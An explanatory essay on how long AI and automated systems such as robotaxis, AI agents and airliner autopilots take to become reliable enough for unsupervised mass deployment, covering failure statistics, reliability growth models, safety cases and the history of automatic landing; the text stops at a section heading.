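# How long AI systems take to become reliable enough for mass deployment, and which of their failures engineering can solve

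## What counts as reliable, as mass deployment and as solvable by engineering?

Automated systems tend to work in demonstrations years before they can run unsupervised. Aircraft autopilots, driverless cars, household robots and the learned models behind chatbots and software agents all have some failures that are too rare to show up in a demonstration but far too common for everyday use.

If a driverless car completes 99% of its trips without trouble, someone who rides in it once a week will meet a problem about every two years. A company that runs 500,000 such trips a week will have 5,000 troubled trips a week, or roughly 30 an hour. Fleets of about that size exist. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week for the robotaxi company Waymo in California alone.

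### Reliability, capability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure over a stated amount of use, such as a mile, an hour or a task. The international standard that NIST, the US standards agency, quotes in its AI guidance also ties reliability to "given conditions". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a claim of reliability as meaningless unless it defines failure, describes the conditions and includes evidence from the exact configuration in use.

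Measured reliability depends on whether a request for human help counts as a failure. A driverless car might pull over because it cannot make sense of a junction, and a remote worker might tell it how to proceed. Pan and colleagues would count a system that recognises its limits and calls for human review as behaving reliably. That rule is sensible for judging a single decision, but it can overstate how well a whole service would run without people. If 1% of 500,000 weekly trips lead to a call for help, people must answer 5,000 calls a week. If they resolve 99% of those calls, only 50 trips fail. Passengers then see a 99.99% success rate, although the cars complete only 99% of trips on their own. A forecast about running the service without people should use the 99% figure.

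Capability is what a system can do at its best. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) solves a given problem on 80% of attempts. In five independent attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The first probability matters to someone picking the best of several drafts, and the second matters to a company that lets the agent issue refunds unattended.

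Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two sets, one of general research and file-handling tasks and one of simulated customer service. They also reworded the instructions and injected faults into the tools. Accuracy rose a good deal across these models, but the combined reliability score rose only moderately on customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. The score deliberately excludes the success rate, so an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets full marks for consistency of outcome. The result is therefore better evidence that a higher average success rate does not by itself make an agent consistent or its mistakes easy to anticipate than that the probability of success stayed the same.

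IEEE, the engineers' professional association, distinguishes reliability, which means performing the intended function, from safety, which means not causing unintended harm. A machine can perform its function perfectly and still cause harm. Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Severity matters because a count of failures can be misleading. By that count, a fleet with 50 troubled trips a week is a hundred times more reliable than one with 5,000. But if all 50 are collisions at speed and nearly all of the 5,000 are cars waiting at the kerb, the fleet with 50 is too dangerous to ride in.

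### Rates, nines and the operating domain

Engineers often count reliability in nines, with each additional nine cutting the failure rate tenfold. Moving from 99% to 99.9% takes the imaginary fleet from 5,000 troubled trips a week to 500, and the next nine takes it to 50. People misjudge how far a system still has to go partly because these large drops in failures barely change the reliability percentage.

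A rate also needs a unit. If the average trip covers five miles and lasts 20 minutes, one troubled trip in 100 equals one problem every 500 miles, or every 33 hours of driving. An advertiser would presumably quote the miles, because the number is larger. The chance of at least one problem also grows with use. If 99% of trips are trouble-free, someone who takes ten trips a week has a 90% chance of a week without a problem, but less than a 1% chance of a year of 500 trips without one. Similarly, an AI agent that must get 100 steps right to finish a job, and gets each one right 99% of the time, finishes 37% of the time. These calculations assume that failures are independent, and Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying probabilities this way when the parts tend to fail together, as several copies of one AI model do.

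Failure counts are misleading without a measure of how much each system was used. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements (exits from self-driving mode, not crashes) from the Californian road tests of Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile, since a company that drives more will have more disengagements.

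Acceptable failure rates also vary widely between activities. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An autopilot can disconnect far more often than that in calm air without endangering anyone, as long as a pilot is ready to fly the aircraft.

Every such figure applies only within an operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and tasks in which a system is allowed to work unsupervised. The navigation software of the Ariane 4 rocket worked well on that rocket, but engineers reused it on the Ariane 5, which flew a different path, and the first launch ended in an explosion. A narrow domain can make a hard problem easy. Driverless shuttles have carried airport passengers for decades on fixed courses closed off by barriers.

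### Who responds when something goes wrong

For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts features by the division of work between person and machine:

- Level 0: a person drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking.
- Level 1: the system steers or controls speed, but not both.
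- Level 2: the system steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving within its domain, and a person takes over on request.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving within its domain and also copes with its own failures.
- Level 5: as Level 4, but anywhere a typical driver could reasonably drive.

Suppose a crash ahead blocks the car's lane. At Level 2 the driver has to notice it and act at once, whether or not the car gives a warning. At Level 3 the person may have stopped watching the road but must stay able to drive. The system issues a request to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes the wheel. At Level 4 nobody on board has to respond. If the system cannot continue, it must bring the car to a stable stop by itself, for example on the hard shoulder.

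A human fallback is a person, in the car or in a distant office, who is expected to help or take over when the system cannot cope. In remote assistance, a distant worker gives advice while the system still controls the car's motion. For example, the worker might look through the car's cameras, see that the object in the lane is an empty bag, and tell the system to proceed. In teleoperation, which SAE International calls remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes. A car that relies on a remote person to take over when it fails is Level 3 under SAE's standard, even if nobody is in the front seats. A Level 4 car can still receive occasional advice.

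The levels don't measure how often a system fails. According to SAE International, manufacturers assign a level based on what they designed the feature to do, and no complete set of tests could confirm it. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver is intervening. Similarly, a Level 3 user remains responsible for taking over from the system even after falling asleep. A company that announces it "has Level 4" may therefore mean an airport shuttle, a test car or a citywide taxi service, and only the operating domain and the failure rate distinguish them.

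### Four milestones that forecasts confuse

A first demonstration shows that a system can do the task at least once, under conditions its makers chose. It is evidence of capability but only weak evidence of reliability. A car that runs into trouble on one trip in ten still has a 35% chance of making ten trips in a row without trouble, and a company can film on another day if the first attempt goes badly.

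A supervised product is one that customers use while a person watches it or checks its output. Many people can adopt such a product before it is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues point to coding assistants, which spread widely despite their errors because programmers review the code before it takes effect. They add that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. High sales of a supervised product are therefore weak evidence that the supervisor can soon be removed.

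In an unsupervised service in a limited domain, nobody watches each action, though remote staff may help with hard cases. Waymo's driverless rides are at this stage. The company chooses the streets, weather and speeds, and can withdraw from any of them when the failure rate there is too high.

Mass deployment is routine unsupervised use that makes up a substantial share of an activity, and 10% is a reasonable floor. The floor is a convention, but without one a forecaster could claim at almost any point that mass deployment had arrived. The choice of activity matters just as much, because robotaxis could carry a tenth of all taxi passengers in one city while making up a negligible part of a country's car travel. A forecast should therefore state which activity the 10% refers to. Reaching the threshold also takes factories, permits and customers, so a system may be reliable enough for years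 before it gets there.

Someone who predicts "driverless cars by 2030" could mean any of the four. The prediction might already be true of the demonstration and still prove badly wrong about driverless cars doing a tenth of all driving.

### When engineering has solved a failure

Whether engineering can solve a problem is too broad a question to ask about a whole machine. It becomes answerable for one kind of failure at a time, with a test in four parts:

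1. Do engineers know the cause?
2. Does a remedy exist?
3. Can they verify that the remedy works?
4. Does the failure then stay away?

The cause of a failure can be hard to find because it may lie in how components interact, even when each seems to work. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and makes the wrong repair.

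For the later parts of the test, reliability engineers repeatedly report, analyse and correct failures, and compare the failure rate before and after each correction. The comparison takes a lot of operating data. If a fault used to appear once per million miles, then 100,000 miles without it are weak evidence of a repair, because an unrepaired car would pass that trial about nine times in ten. Real records are even noisier. In the Californian data, Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the uneven scatter of events from month to month, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. Retraining a model is also, in effect, a repair, so what engineers verified on the old version may not hold for the new one.

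Failures fall into three classes under this test. A failure is removed if engineers have found and fixed its cause and it has not returned at a meaningful rate in later use. For example, a connector that fits only one way stops people from inserting a plug the wrong way round. A failure is contained if it persists but restrictions, redundancy or human fallback limit how often it happens or how much harm it does. Tyres still puncture, for example, but a spare wheel reduces the harm to a delay. A failure is open if no known method gives the reliability that the use requires. Autocorrect still changes unfamiliar surnames into ordinary words, because the same letters can be a typing error or a name and no method tells them apart every time.

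Autocorrect also shows that a failure's class depends on how the system is used. The failure is contained if someone reads the message before sending it, but open if a system must send thousands of messages unreviewed. Similarly, a company that keeps its cars off motorways has contained their motorway failures without removing any. A recent repair doesn't count as removal until the cars have driven enough miles to test it. Until then, the failure is contained if something else limits the harm, and open otherwise.

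Older engineering work makes similar distinctions. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, list fault removal and fault tolerance as separate means to a dependable system. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, prefer eliminating a hazard to guarding against it, partly because guards introduce failures of their own. For example, in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown of the core. Containment, however, can work even when nobody knows the cause of a failure.

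Researchers disagree about how much engineering can achieve in complicated systems. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable where parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads quickly, because every added safeguard adds complexity. Dulac and colleagues accept his warning about redundant safeguards but find his conclusion too pessimistic, because designers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or replace a dangerous material. Their reply seems right for hazards that designers can remove, but it helps less when the hazard is part of the task. For example, designers can't separate a car on a public street from pedestrians as they can an airport shuttle.

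Operators sometimes use a system despite a failure that engineers have not solved. Foam broke away from the Space Shuttle's fuel tank during launches for two decades, and Dulac and colleagues record that every attempt to fix it failed. NASA kept flying the Shuttle, with more than 3,000 waivers in force for a list of just over 4,000 critical components. Whether an operator will accept a failure is a separate question from whether engineers can remove it, and depends on who bears the risk and how many people are exposed.

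## Why does each gain in reliability take so long to make and to prove?

In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in a prototype from the Google project that became Waymo. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. He later led self-driving development at Tesla for five years. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in October 2025 why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy described a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and he said each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work as the one before. By his rough count, his team achieved two or three nines in five years, with more still to go.

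Karpathy doesn't expect every product to take this long, because he thinks the gap between demo and product is widest where failure can do serious harm. He includes serious software as well as driving, since one software mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, describes a steeper increase in effort. Google's early team set itself two tests: 100,000 autonomous miles, and ten 100-mile routes without intervention. It passed both in roughly 18 months, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov*. But in a 2026 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Dolgov said that a working demo is at best 1% of the work and that further nines of reliability take ten times more effort. Both remarks come from Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, an automated summary, so his own wording may have been looser.

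The two rules lead to very different totals. Suppose a product needs six nines and the demo supplies the first. The demo is a sixth of the work if every nine takes the same effort, but less than a hundred-thousandth if each nine takes ten times as much as the last. Under the tenfold rule, Dolgov's 1% would fit a product that needs only two nines more than its demo. Neither rule comes with measurements, though, and "work" could mean engineers' hours, money, miles or years.

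Kevin Kelly reports both versions as technologists' folklore in *The March of Nines* (The Technium). He suggests that the effort doesn't fall with practice because a team can rarely reach the next nine by doing more of what it already does. To move a web service from 99.9% to 99.99% uptime, a team needs new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and probably a different way of organising its staff.

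Karpathy and Dolgov may both be right if one is counting years and the other is counting repairs. The problems left to fix at each stage help show how.

### The long tail

Some kinds of failure are far more common than others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that starts with a fixed number of faults, each of which causes failures at its own rate. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers fix them first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they are harder to find, and each repair improves reliability by less than the one before.

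Some faults cause errors far more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1984 study in which Edward Adams examined faults in IBM's software. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No tester would wait that long, but if 5,000 customers run the program around the clock, one of them will meet any given fault of this kind about once a year. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from fixing a small number of high-rate faults that users met early. For software that had been in use for some time, he advised the typical customer to wait to repair a fault until it caused trouble, partly because repairs introduce new faults.

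An imaginary car shows how such a tail slows progress. Suppose it has these failures when testing begins:

| Number of kinds | Each kind occurs once per | Together they cause one failure per |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 miles | 100 miles |
| 100 | 100,000 miles | 1,000 miles |
| 1,000 | 10 million miles | 10,000 miles |
| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | 100,000 miles |

Engineers fix each kind of failure for good the first time it happens. After 10,000 miles they have almost certainly seen and fixed all ten of the common kinds, and the car fails about once per 1,000 miles. To gain the next nine of reliability, they must fix the 100 kinds in the second row, which takes about a million miles. The nine after that takes about 100 million miles and 1,000 repairs. Each nine needs ten times as many repairs as the last and a hundred times as many miles.

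A car without a long tail of rare failures would improve much faster. If it had only the 100 kinds of failure in the second row, engineers would find more than 99% of them within 500,000 miles. Progress is slow because some kinds of failure are so much rarer than others, and it would be slow even if every repair were quick and perfect.

### How reliability grows with use

Engineers found a similar pattern in real machines long before driverless cars. In 1964 James Duane of General Electric plotted failures against operating time for several kinds of equipment under development, and the cumulative failure rates fell along nearly straight lines on logarithmic paper. Larry Crow, then working for the US Army, gave the pattern a statistical form in the 1970s. In this model, the expected number of failures up to exposure t is

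N(t) = a·t^b

Here t may be miles, hours or tasks, a sets the scale, and b describes how quickly the system improves. If b is 1, failures keep arriving at the same pace and nothing has improved. If b is below 1, they arrive more and more slowly. The current failure rate is the slope of this curve:

r(t) = a·b·t^(b−1)

If exposure grows by a factor of k, the failure rate is multiplied by k^(b−1). Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore requires k = 10^(1/(1−b)), which is 100 times the exposure when b = 0.5.

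Suppose a fleet has 100 failures in its first million miles and b is 0.5. At that point it fails about once per 20,000 miles, which is better than its average of once per 10,000 because it has been improving. By 100 million miles it has had 1,000 failures in all and fails once per 200,000 miles. The imaginary car in the table follows roughly the same curve, because each row has ten times as many kinds of failure, each a hundred times rarer.

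Littlewood and Strigini give the failure record of a command and control system under test, which comes close to this. The 40th failure came after 6,380 units of running time and the 130th after 74,364, which implies a b of about 0.48. Between those two failures, total running time grew nearly 12-fold, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Littlewood and Strigini stress that this is one program, though they report the same diminishing returns throughout their work.

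A hundredfold increase in exposure sounds prohibitive, but a growing fleet can supply it. If exposure grows tenfold every two years, it grows a hundredfold in four, so with b = 0.5 each nine takes four years. The answer is sensitive to b:

| b | Extra exposure for each nine | Years for each nine, if exposure grows tenfold every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 times | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 4 |
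| 0.7 | about 2,150 times | 6.7 |

This would reconcile the two accounts. With b = 0.5, each nine takes ten times as many repairs, as in Dolgov's rule, but the same number of years, as in Karpathy's account. Progress can therefore look steady from year to year even when learning per mile is very slow. Karpathy's team gained two or three nines in five years, about twice the rate of one nine every four years, which would require a much lower b, faster growth in exposure, or both.

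Exposure has sometimes grown tenfold in two years or less. Waymo's driverless mileage rose from one million to 100 million in about two and a half years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet's Robotaxi Unit Waymo Announces Covering 100M Driverless Miles*. Buteau reports that the next 100 million took about seven months, and doubling at that pace gives roughly a tenfold rise every two years. But no fleet can keep growing that fast forever. Dolgov told the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that Waymo was driving about four million miles a week. At that rate, going from 200 million miles to 20 billion would take about 95 years and, with b = 0.5, would add one nine of reliability.

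### Where the growth curve breaks

The curve applies when engineers keep repairing much the same system in much the same conditions. A redesign can improve reliability faster than the curve predicts. Dolgov has said that Waymo and Google's AI researchers used deep neural networks to cut the error rate of pedestrian detection a hundredfold within months, as Buteau notes. That is a gain of two nines, though for one component and not the whole car. Dolgov also describes the move to Waymo's fifth-generation system, which made AI the core of the software, as a discontinuous jump.

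Self-driving companies disagree about whether newer AI models could provide a larger jump in reliability. Some of Waymo's rivals rely on a single "end-to-end" model, which turns sensor data directly into driving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, replies that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car can't try again when they do. Waymo gains if he is right, since slow progress favours the company that started first. Dolgov gave a more specific reason on Cheeky Pint. He said a developer can retrain an existing model that reads images and text to produce a path for the car instead of words. The result drives surprisingly well in ordinary conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. He thinks it could be enough for driver assistance, where a person makes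 up for the missing reliability.

So a better model can quickly produce a good demo and still leave the tail of rare failures. It might also shorten the tail, if training on one failure teaches it to handle many related ones. In the growth model, that would mean a lower b. If b fell from 0.5 to 0.3, each extra nine would require 27 times as much exposure instead of 100 times, which is still a lot of driving.

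A new operating domain can push the failure rate back up. Dolgov says Waymo can't "just plop" its San Francisco driving system down in London; it first has to collect data, specialise the system and validate it. Driving on the left is fairly easy for a computer, he says, but winter weather requires heated and self-cleaning sensors and better control on slippery roads. More generally, Littlewood and Strigini write that engineers can't use tests in one environment to calculate how reliable a program will be in another.

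Most reliability growth models assume that software repairs work, or at least that the bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad repair can do unlimited damage in a safety-critical system. To be confident that a repair hasn't made the system worse, engineers would need to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A company that updates its software every few weeks may never run any one version for that long.

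### Errors over many steps

Longer jobs require greater reliability at every step because errors compound. If any error ruins the job, a 20-step job succeeds about 82% of the time at 99% reliability per step (0.99^20) and about 98% of the time at 99.9% (0.999^20). To finish a 1,000-step job 99% of the time, a system would need 99.999% reliability per step. For a job ten times as long to succeed as often, the error rate per step must be about a tenth as high. An AI agent can therefore improve a great deal but seem no more reliable to its users because they have started giving it longer jobs.

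Correcting errors along the way improves these odds. If a coding agent tests each change and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes the 20-step job 98% of the time instead of 82%. Physical machines benefit less because they can't undo some errors, such as dropping a glass or hitting a kerb.

Errors can also cause further errors. A model that learned to drive only by copying good drivers has seen few examples of a car drifting half out of its lane, because good drivers seldom let that happen. One small mistake can put it in a position where another is more likely. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of making its first mistake, and never recovers. Over 20 steps, it will spend an average of about two steps in error, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only one step. Over 40 steps, the average is about seven.

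Dolgov says this is one reason that watching people drive isn't enough. Waymo also trains its system in a simulator, where the model's choices affect what happens next and it receives a reward for driving well. A separate model, which Waymo calls the critic, helps evaluate the driving.

### How many clean miles prove a failure rate?

A fleet that stalls every few thousand miles produces plenty of data on stalling, so engineers can watch the rate fall. By its 130th failure, the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied had run for 70 times its estimated mean time to failure. No regulator would let a company have 130 fatal crashes in order to learn from them, so the evidence about fatal crashes has to consist mainly of miles driven without one.

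If a system completes n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per mile. To see why, suppose the system fails with probability p on each mile, and the miles are independent. Its chance of completing n miles without failure is then (1−p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) for small p. This chance drops to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean run of n miles would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

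Google's early demo looks modest by this measure. Even if the ten 100-mile routes had been a single unbroken run, they would have supported only the claim that the car needed at most one intervention per 333 miles. A clean record is also weak evidence about future performance. Someone who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees n clean miles, should expect only a 50% chance that the next n miles will be clean.

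Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same statistics to driverless cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe on this measure. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

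A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing the test by driving that far without one. A fleet ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the car was not to blame. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

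Testers can measure safety sooner by counting injuries instead of deaths, because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for injuries was about 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. But a low injury rate proves a low death rate only if the two are related for driverless cars as they are for human drivers. They may not be, since a driverless car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions and still, very rarely, fail to detect a lorry across the motorway.

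In 2016 these figures meant that no company could prove its cars safe before launching them, though it might do so afterwards. A fleet that drives four million miles a week covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But a company that pools miles from several software versions assumes that no update made the car worse.

### Why some rates are beyond testing

Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to one per billion hours. Showing that a system meets this limit takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical testing programme could confirm such low failure rates. Their example used an even stricter limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight.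 A system that only just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testers running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought that costs would rarely allow more than ten copies.

One study examined whether reliability growth models could save time by extrapolating from earlier repairs. It used data from an experiment in which researchers had removed faults from six programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six repairs. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

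Faster testing helps with some systems. If a machine receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing would be enough. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so testers can't speed up its testing this way. They also have to decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

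Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year through a slightly different argument. They thought statistical methods worked well for modest reliability targets, and that engineers could often check whether a reliability growth model was predicting accurately. At very high levels of reliability, however, failures are too rare to provide much information about the failure rate, and a more sophisticated model can't make up for the missing data. They did not consider such targets unreasonable, because even at one failure per billion hours, a critical system on 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 30 years.

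These arguments show only that testing before launch cannot prove a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. A system may well have such a rate, and long service may eventually show it. The arguments also don't rule out every other kind of evidence.

### Evidence from beyond the test track

Simulation can provide far more driving experience than roads can. According to Buteau, Dolgov reported in 2018 that Waymo was simulating the equivalent of 25,000 cars driving all day. At 25 miles per hour, that fleet would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in less than three weeks. Simulation can also repeat rare events. When a test driver took over for safety reasons, Waymo could generate hundreds or thousands of variations of the scene and check whether a fix worked in all of them.

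To count simulated miles as proof, however, a company has to assume that the simulator presents situations about as often as they occur in reality, that its simulated pedestrians and wet roads behave like real ones, and that its automatic judge recognises bad driving. The first assumption is especially doubtful because of the long tail of rare situations. If the simulator omits the kinds of situation behind 10% of fatal crashes, a perfect simulated record gives no evidence of how the car would handle them, even over billions of miles. Companies still need real driving to find out what the simulator lacks.

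Redundancy can make a system fail far less often, but the gain depends on how independently its components fail. Suppose a computer fails once per 100,000 hours, a rate engineers can measure. If two such computers fail independently and either can do the job alone, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is too rare to measure directly. But if just 1% of failures affect both computers, they will fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often.

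It is reasonable to assume that failures are independent when they come from worn-out parts, but less so when they come from design mistakes. Two copies of the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. Engineers have tried having separate teams write different versions, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can show that such versions fail independently at the rates in question, because joint failures would be too rare to count. Joint failures were frequent enough to count in a 1986 experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because some inputs are hard for everyone.

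Different types of sensor are more likely to fail independently, because their physical weaknesses differ. On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov points out that darkness blinds a camera but not lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and that radar still works in thick fog. But Waymo feeds data from all three into one system, so an error in how that system interprets the data can cause a failure even when every sensor is working.

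Another arrangement pairs a complicated system with one so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complicated system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the simple one has any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most about one in ten million. Engineers then don't have to guess how often two faulty programs fail together. But they need good grounds for the one-in-1,000 figure, and the task must have a simple backup. A driverless car can use stopping as a simple backup on a quiet street, but stopping on a motorway can be dangerous.

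NASA's formal methods group, which Butler ran, argued that engineers should build life-critical systems by the most rigorous means available, particularly mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, because testing can't measure a failure rate of one in a billion. Such a proof covers every input, including those that would take 5,000 years to turn up in testing, but it is only as good as the specification. Engineers can state exactly what a braking controller should do when it receives a certain signal, but they can't write down which patterns of pixels show a child, so the method can't verify a driverless car's perception, the part that most needs it.

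### Safety cases and what they assume

Developers combine all of this in a safety case, a written argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It might cite road tests and simulation to argue that the car will detect pedestrians in its operating domain, and a hardware analysis to argue that it will stop safely if a sensor fails. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for such claims to be explicit, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Critics can then challenge a particular claim or assumption instead of arguing over whether the system is "safe".

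A safety case can support a stronger conclusion than testing alone, but it relies partly on judgement. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) emphasise that it is rarely possible to be certain of a claim about safety or reliability, and they expect experts' opinions to continue to matter. A small doubt about the argument can account for most of the expected failure rate. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails once per billion hours, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and the true rate is once per million. The average failure rate is then about 11 per billion hours, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Further analysis that lowered the first figure to one failure per ten billion hours would barely change this average, so lowering it substantially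 requires reducing the doubt.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining evidence from several sources raises the level of reliability engineers can justify, but not as far as the most demanding targets. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out the same difficulty in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but according to its own guidance, such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

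Developers can avoid part of the problem by starting small. A safety case needs to justify only the next step, such as 100 cars in one suburb, and a fleet of that size would cause few deaths even if the argument were wrong. At 22 million miles a year, 100 cars as dangerous as human drivers would be involved in a death about once in four years, and cars ten times as dangerous would be involved in two or three a year. Evidence from those miles then allows the safety case for 1,000 cars to rely less on judgement. This is slow because each step has to last long enough to reveal problems before the fleet grows, and moving to a new city or redesigning the driving system makes the case rely more on judgement again.

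## How did aviation autopilots become reliable, and what still defeats them?

Autopilots have done most of the flying on airline journeys for decades, yet two pilots still sit in the cockpit. Engineers have made autopilots extremely reliable in the conditions they were built for. They have had much less success with handovers, when pilots must take over a problem the autopilot can't handle.

### From level flight to landing in fog

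In 1912 the American firm Sperry developed a stabiliser that kept an aircraft straight and level. A spinning gyroscope holds its orientation when the aircraft around it tilts, so the device measured the tilt against the gyroscope and moved the control surfaces until the tilt disappeared. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated it near Paris in June 1914, flying past the crowd with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on a wing.

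The stabiliser was useful long before it was very reliable, because if it failed in level flight at 5,000 feet, the pilot had time to notice and take the controls. During a landing the pilot has a few seconds at most, and pilots most needed help with landing in fog, when they couldn't see well enough to take over. British bomber crews had come back from wartime raids to find their airfields fogged in, and after the war a government team, the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, spent nearly two decades on the problem.

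| Year | Milestone | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Sperry demonstrates automatic level flight | – |
| 1945 | A Boeing 247 makes an automatic approach and landing in Britain | 31 |
| 1965 | A Trident airliner touches down automatically on a scheduled passenger flight | 20 |
| 1968 | The Caravelle becomes the first airliner approved for automatic landing in very low visibility | 3 |
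| 1975 | The Trident wins approval for still thicker fog | 7 |

Twenty years passed between an early demonstration of automatic landing and its first use with passengers, and at first crews used the Trident's system only when they could see the runway. Landing in thick fog took up to ten years more. Much of the work in between went into developing guidance accurate enough for ordinary airports and equipment that would keep working after a fault.

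### How an airliner lands itself

An automatic landing goes roughly like this:

1. Two radio beams guide the aircraft down. One comes from beyond the far end of the runway and marks the centreline. The other comes from beside the runway and marks a descent path of about three degrees.
2. Close to the ground, the autopilot stops using the descent beam and relies on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground.
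3. At about 50 feet the autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent, and the autothrottle reduces power.
4. If the aircraft has been pointing into a crosswind, the autopilot lines it up with the runway. After touchdown it follows the centreline beam while the aircraft slows.

A single autopilot that fails at 30 feet could fly the aircraft into the ground, so engineers install several channels, each with its own sensors and computer. With two channels, a comparator can detect a disagreement but can't identify the faulty channel, so it disconnects both and leaves the aircraft in steady flight. This arrangement, called fail-passive, is good enough if the pilots can see the runway or have room to climb away. The Trident had three channels, so two that agreed could outvote the third and continue the landing. Engineers call this fail-operational. Other airliners achieve it with two pairs of computers,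 and the computers in each pair check each other.

Suppose each channel fails once per 1,000 hours and the last, critical part of the landing takes 30 seconds. A single channel would fail in that time on about one landing in 120,000. If failures are independent, two of the three channels would fail on about one landing in five billion. Fairly ordinary parts are good enough because they only have to keep working for those 30 seconds. At a set height, typically 100 or 200 feet, crews confirm that every channel is working and climb away if one isn't. A fault before that point means a delay or a diversion for the airline.

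Airports also help make automatic landing reliable. They have standby transmitters, and monitors that switch off a faulty beam. In fog, controllers keep vehicles and other aircraft away from the antennas, because large metal objects distort the signals. Airlines also limit the weather in which aircraft may land automatically. A Boeing 747-400, for example, may not do so in a headwind above 25 knots. Strong winds seldom come with thick fog, so this limit rarely rules out automatic landing when visibility is poor, and pilots land by hand on windy days. Automatic landing is therefore restricted to a narrow range of conditions, but that range covers the cases in which people perform worst.

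### One catastrophic failure per billion hours

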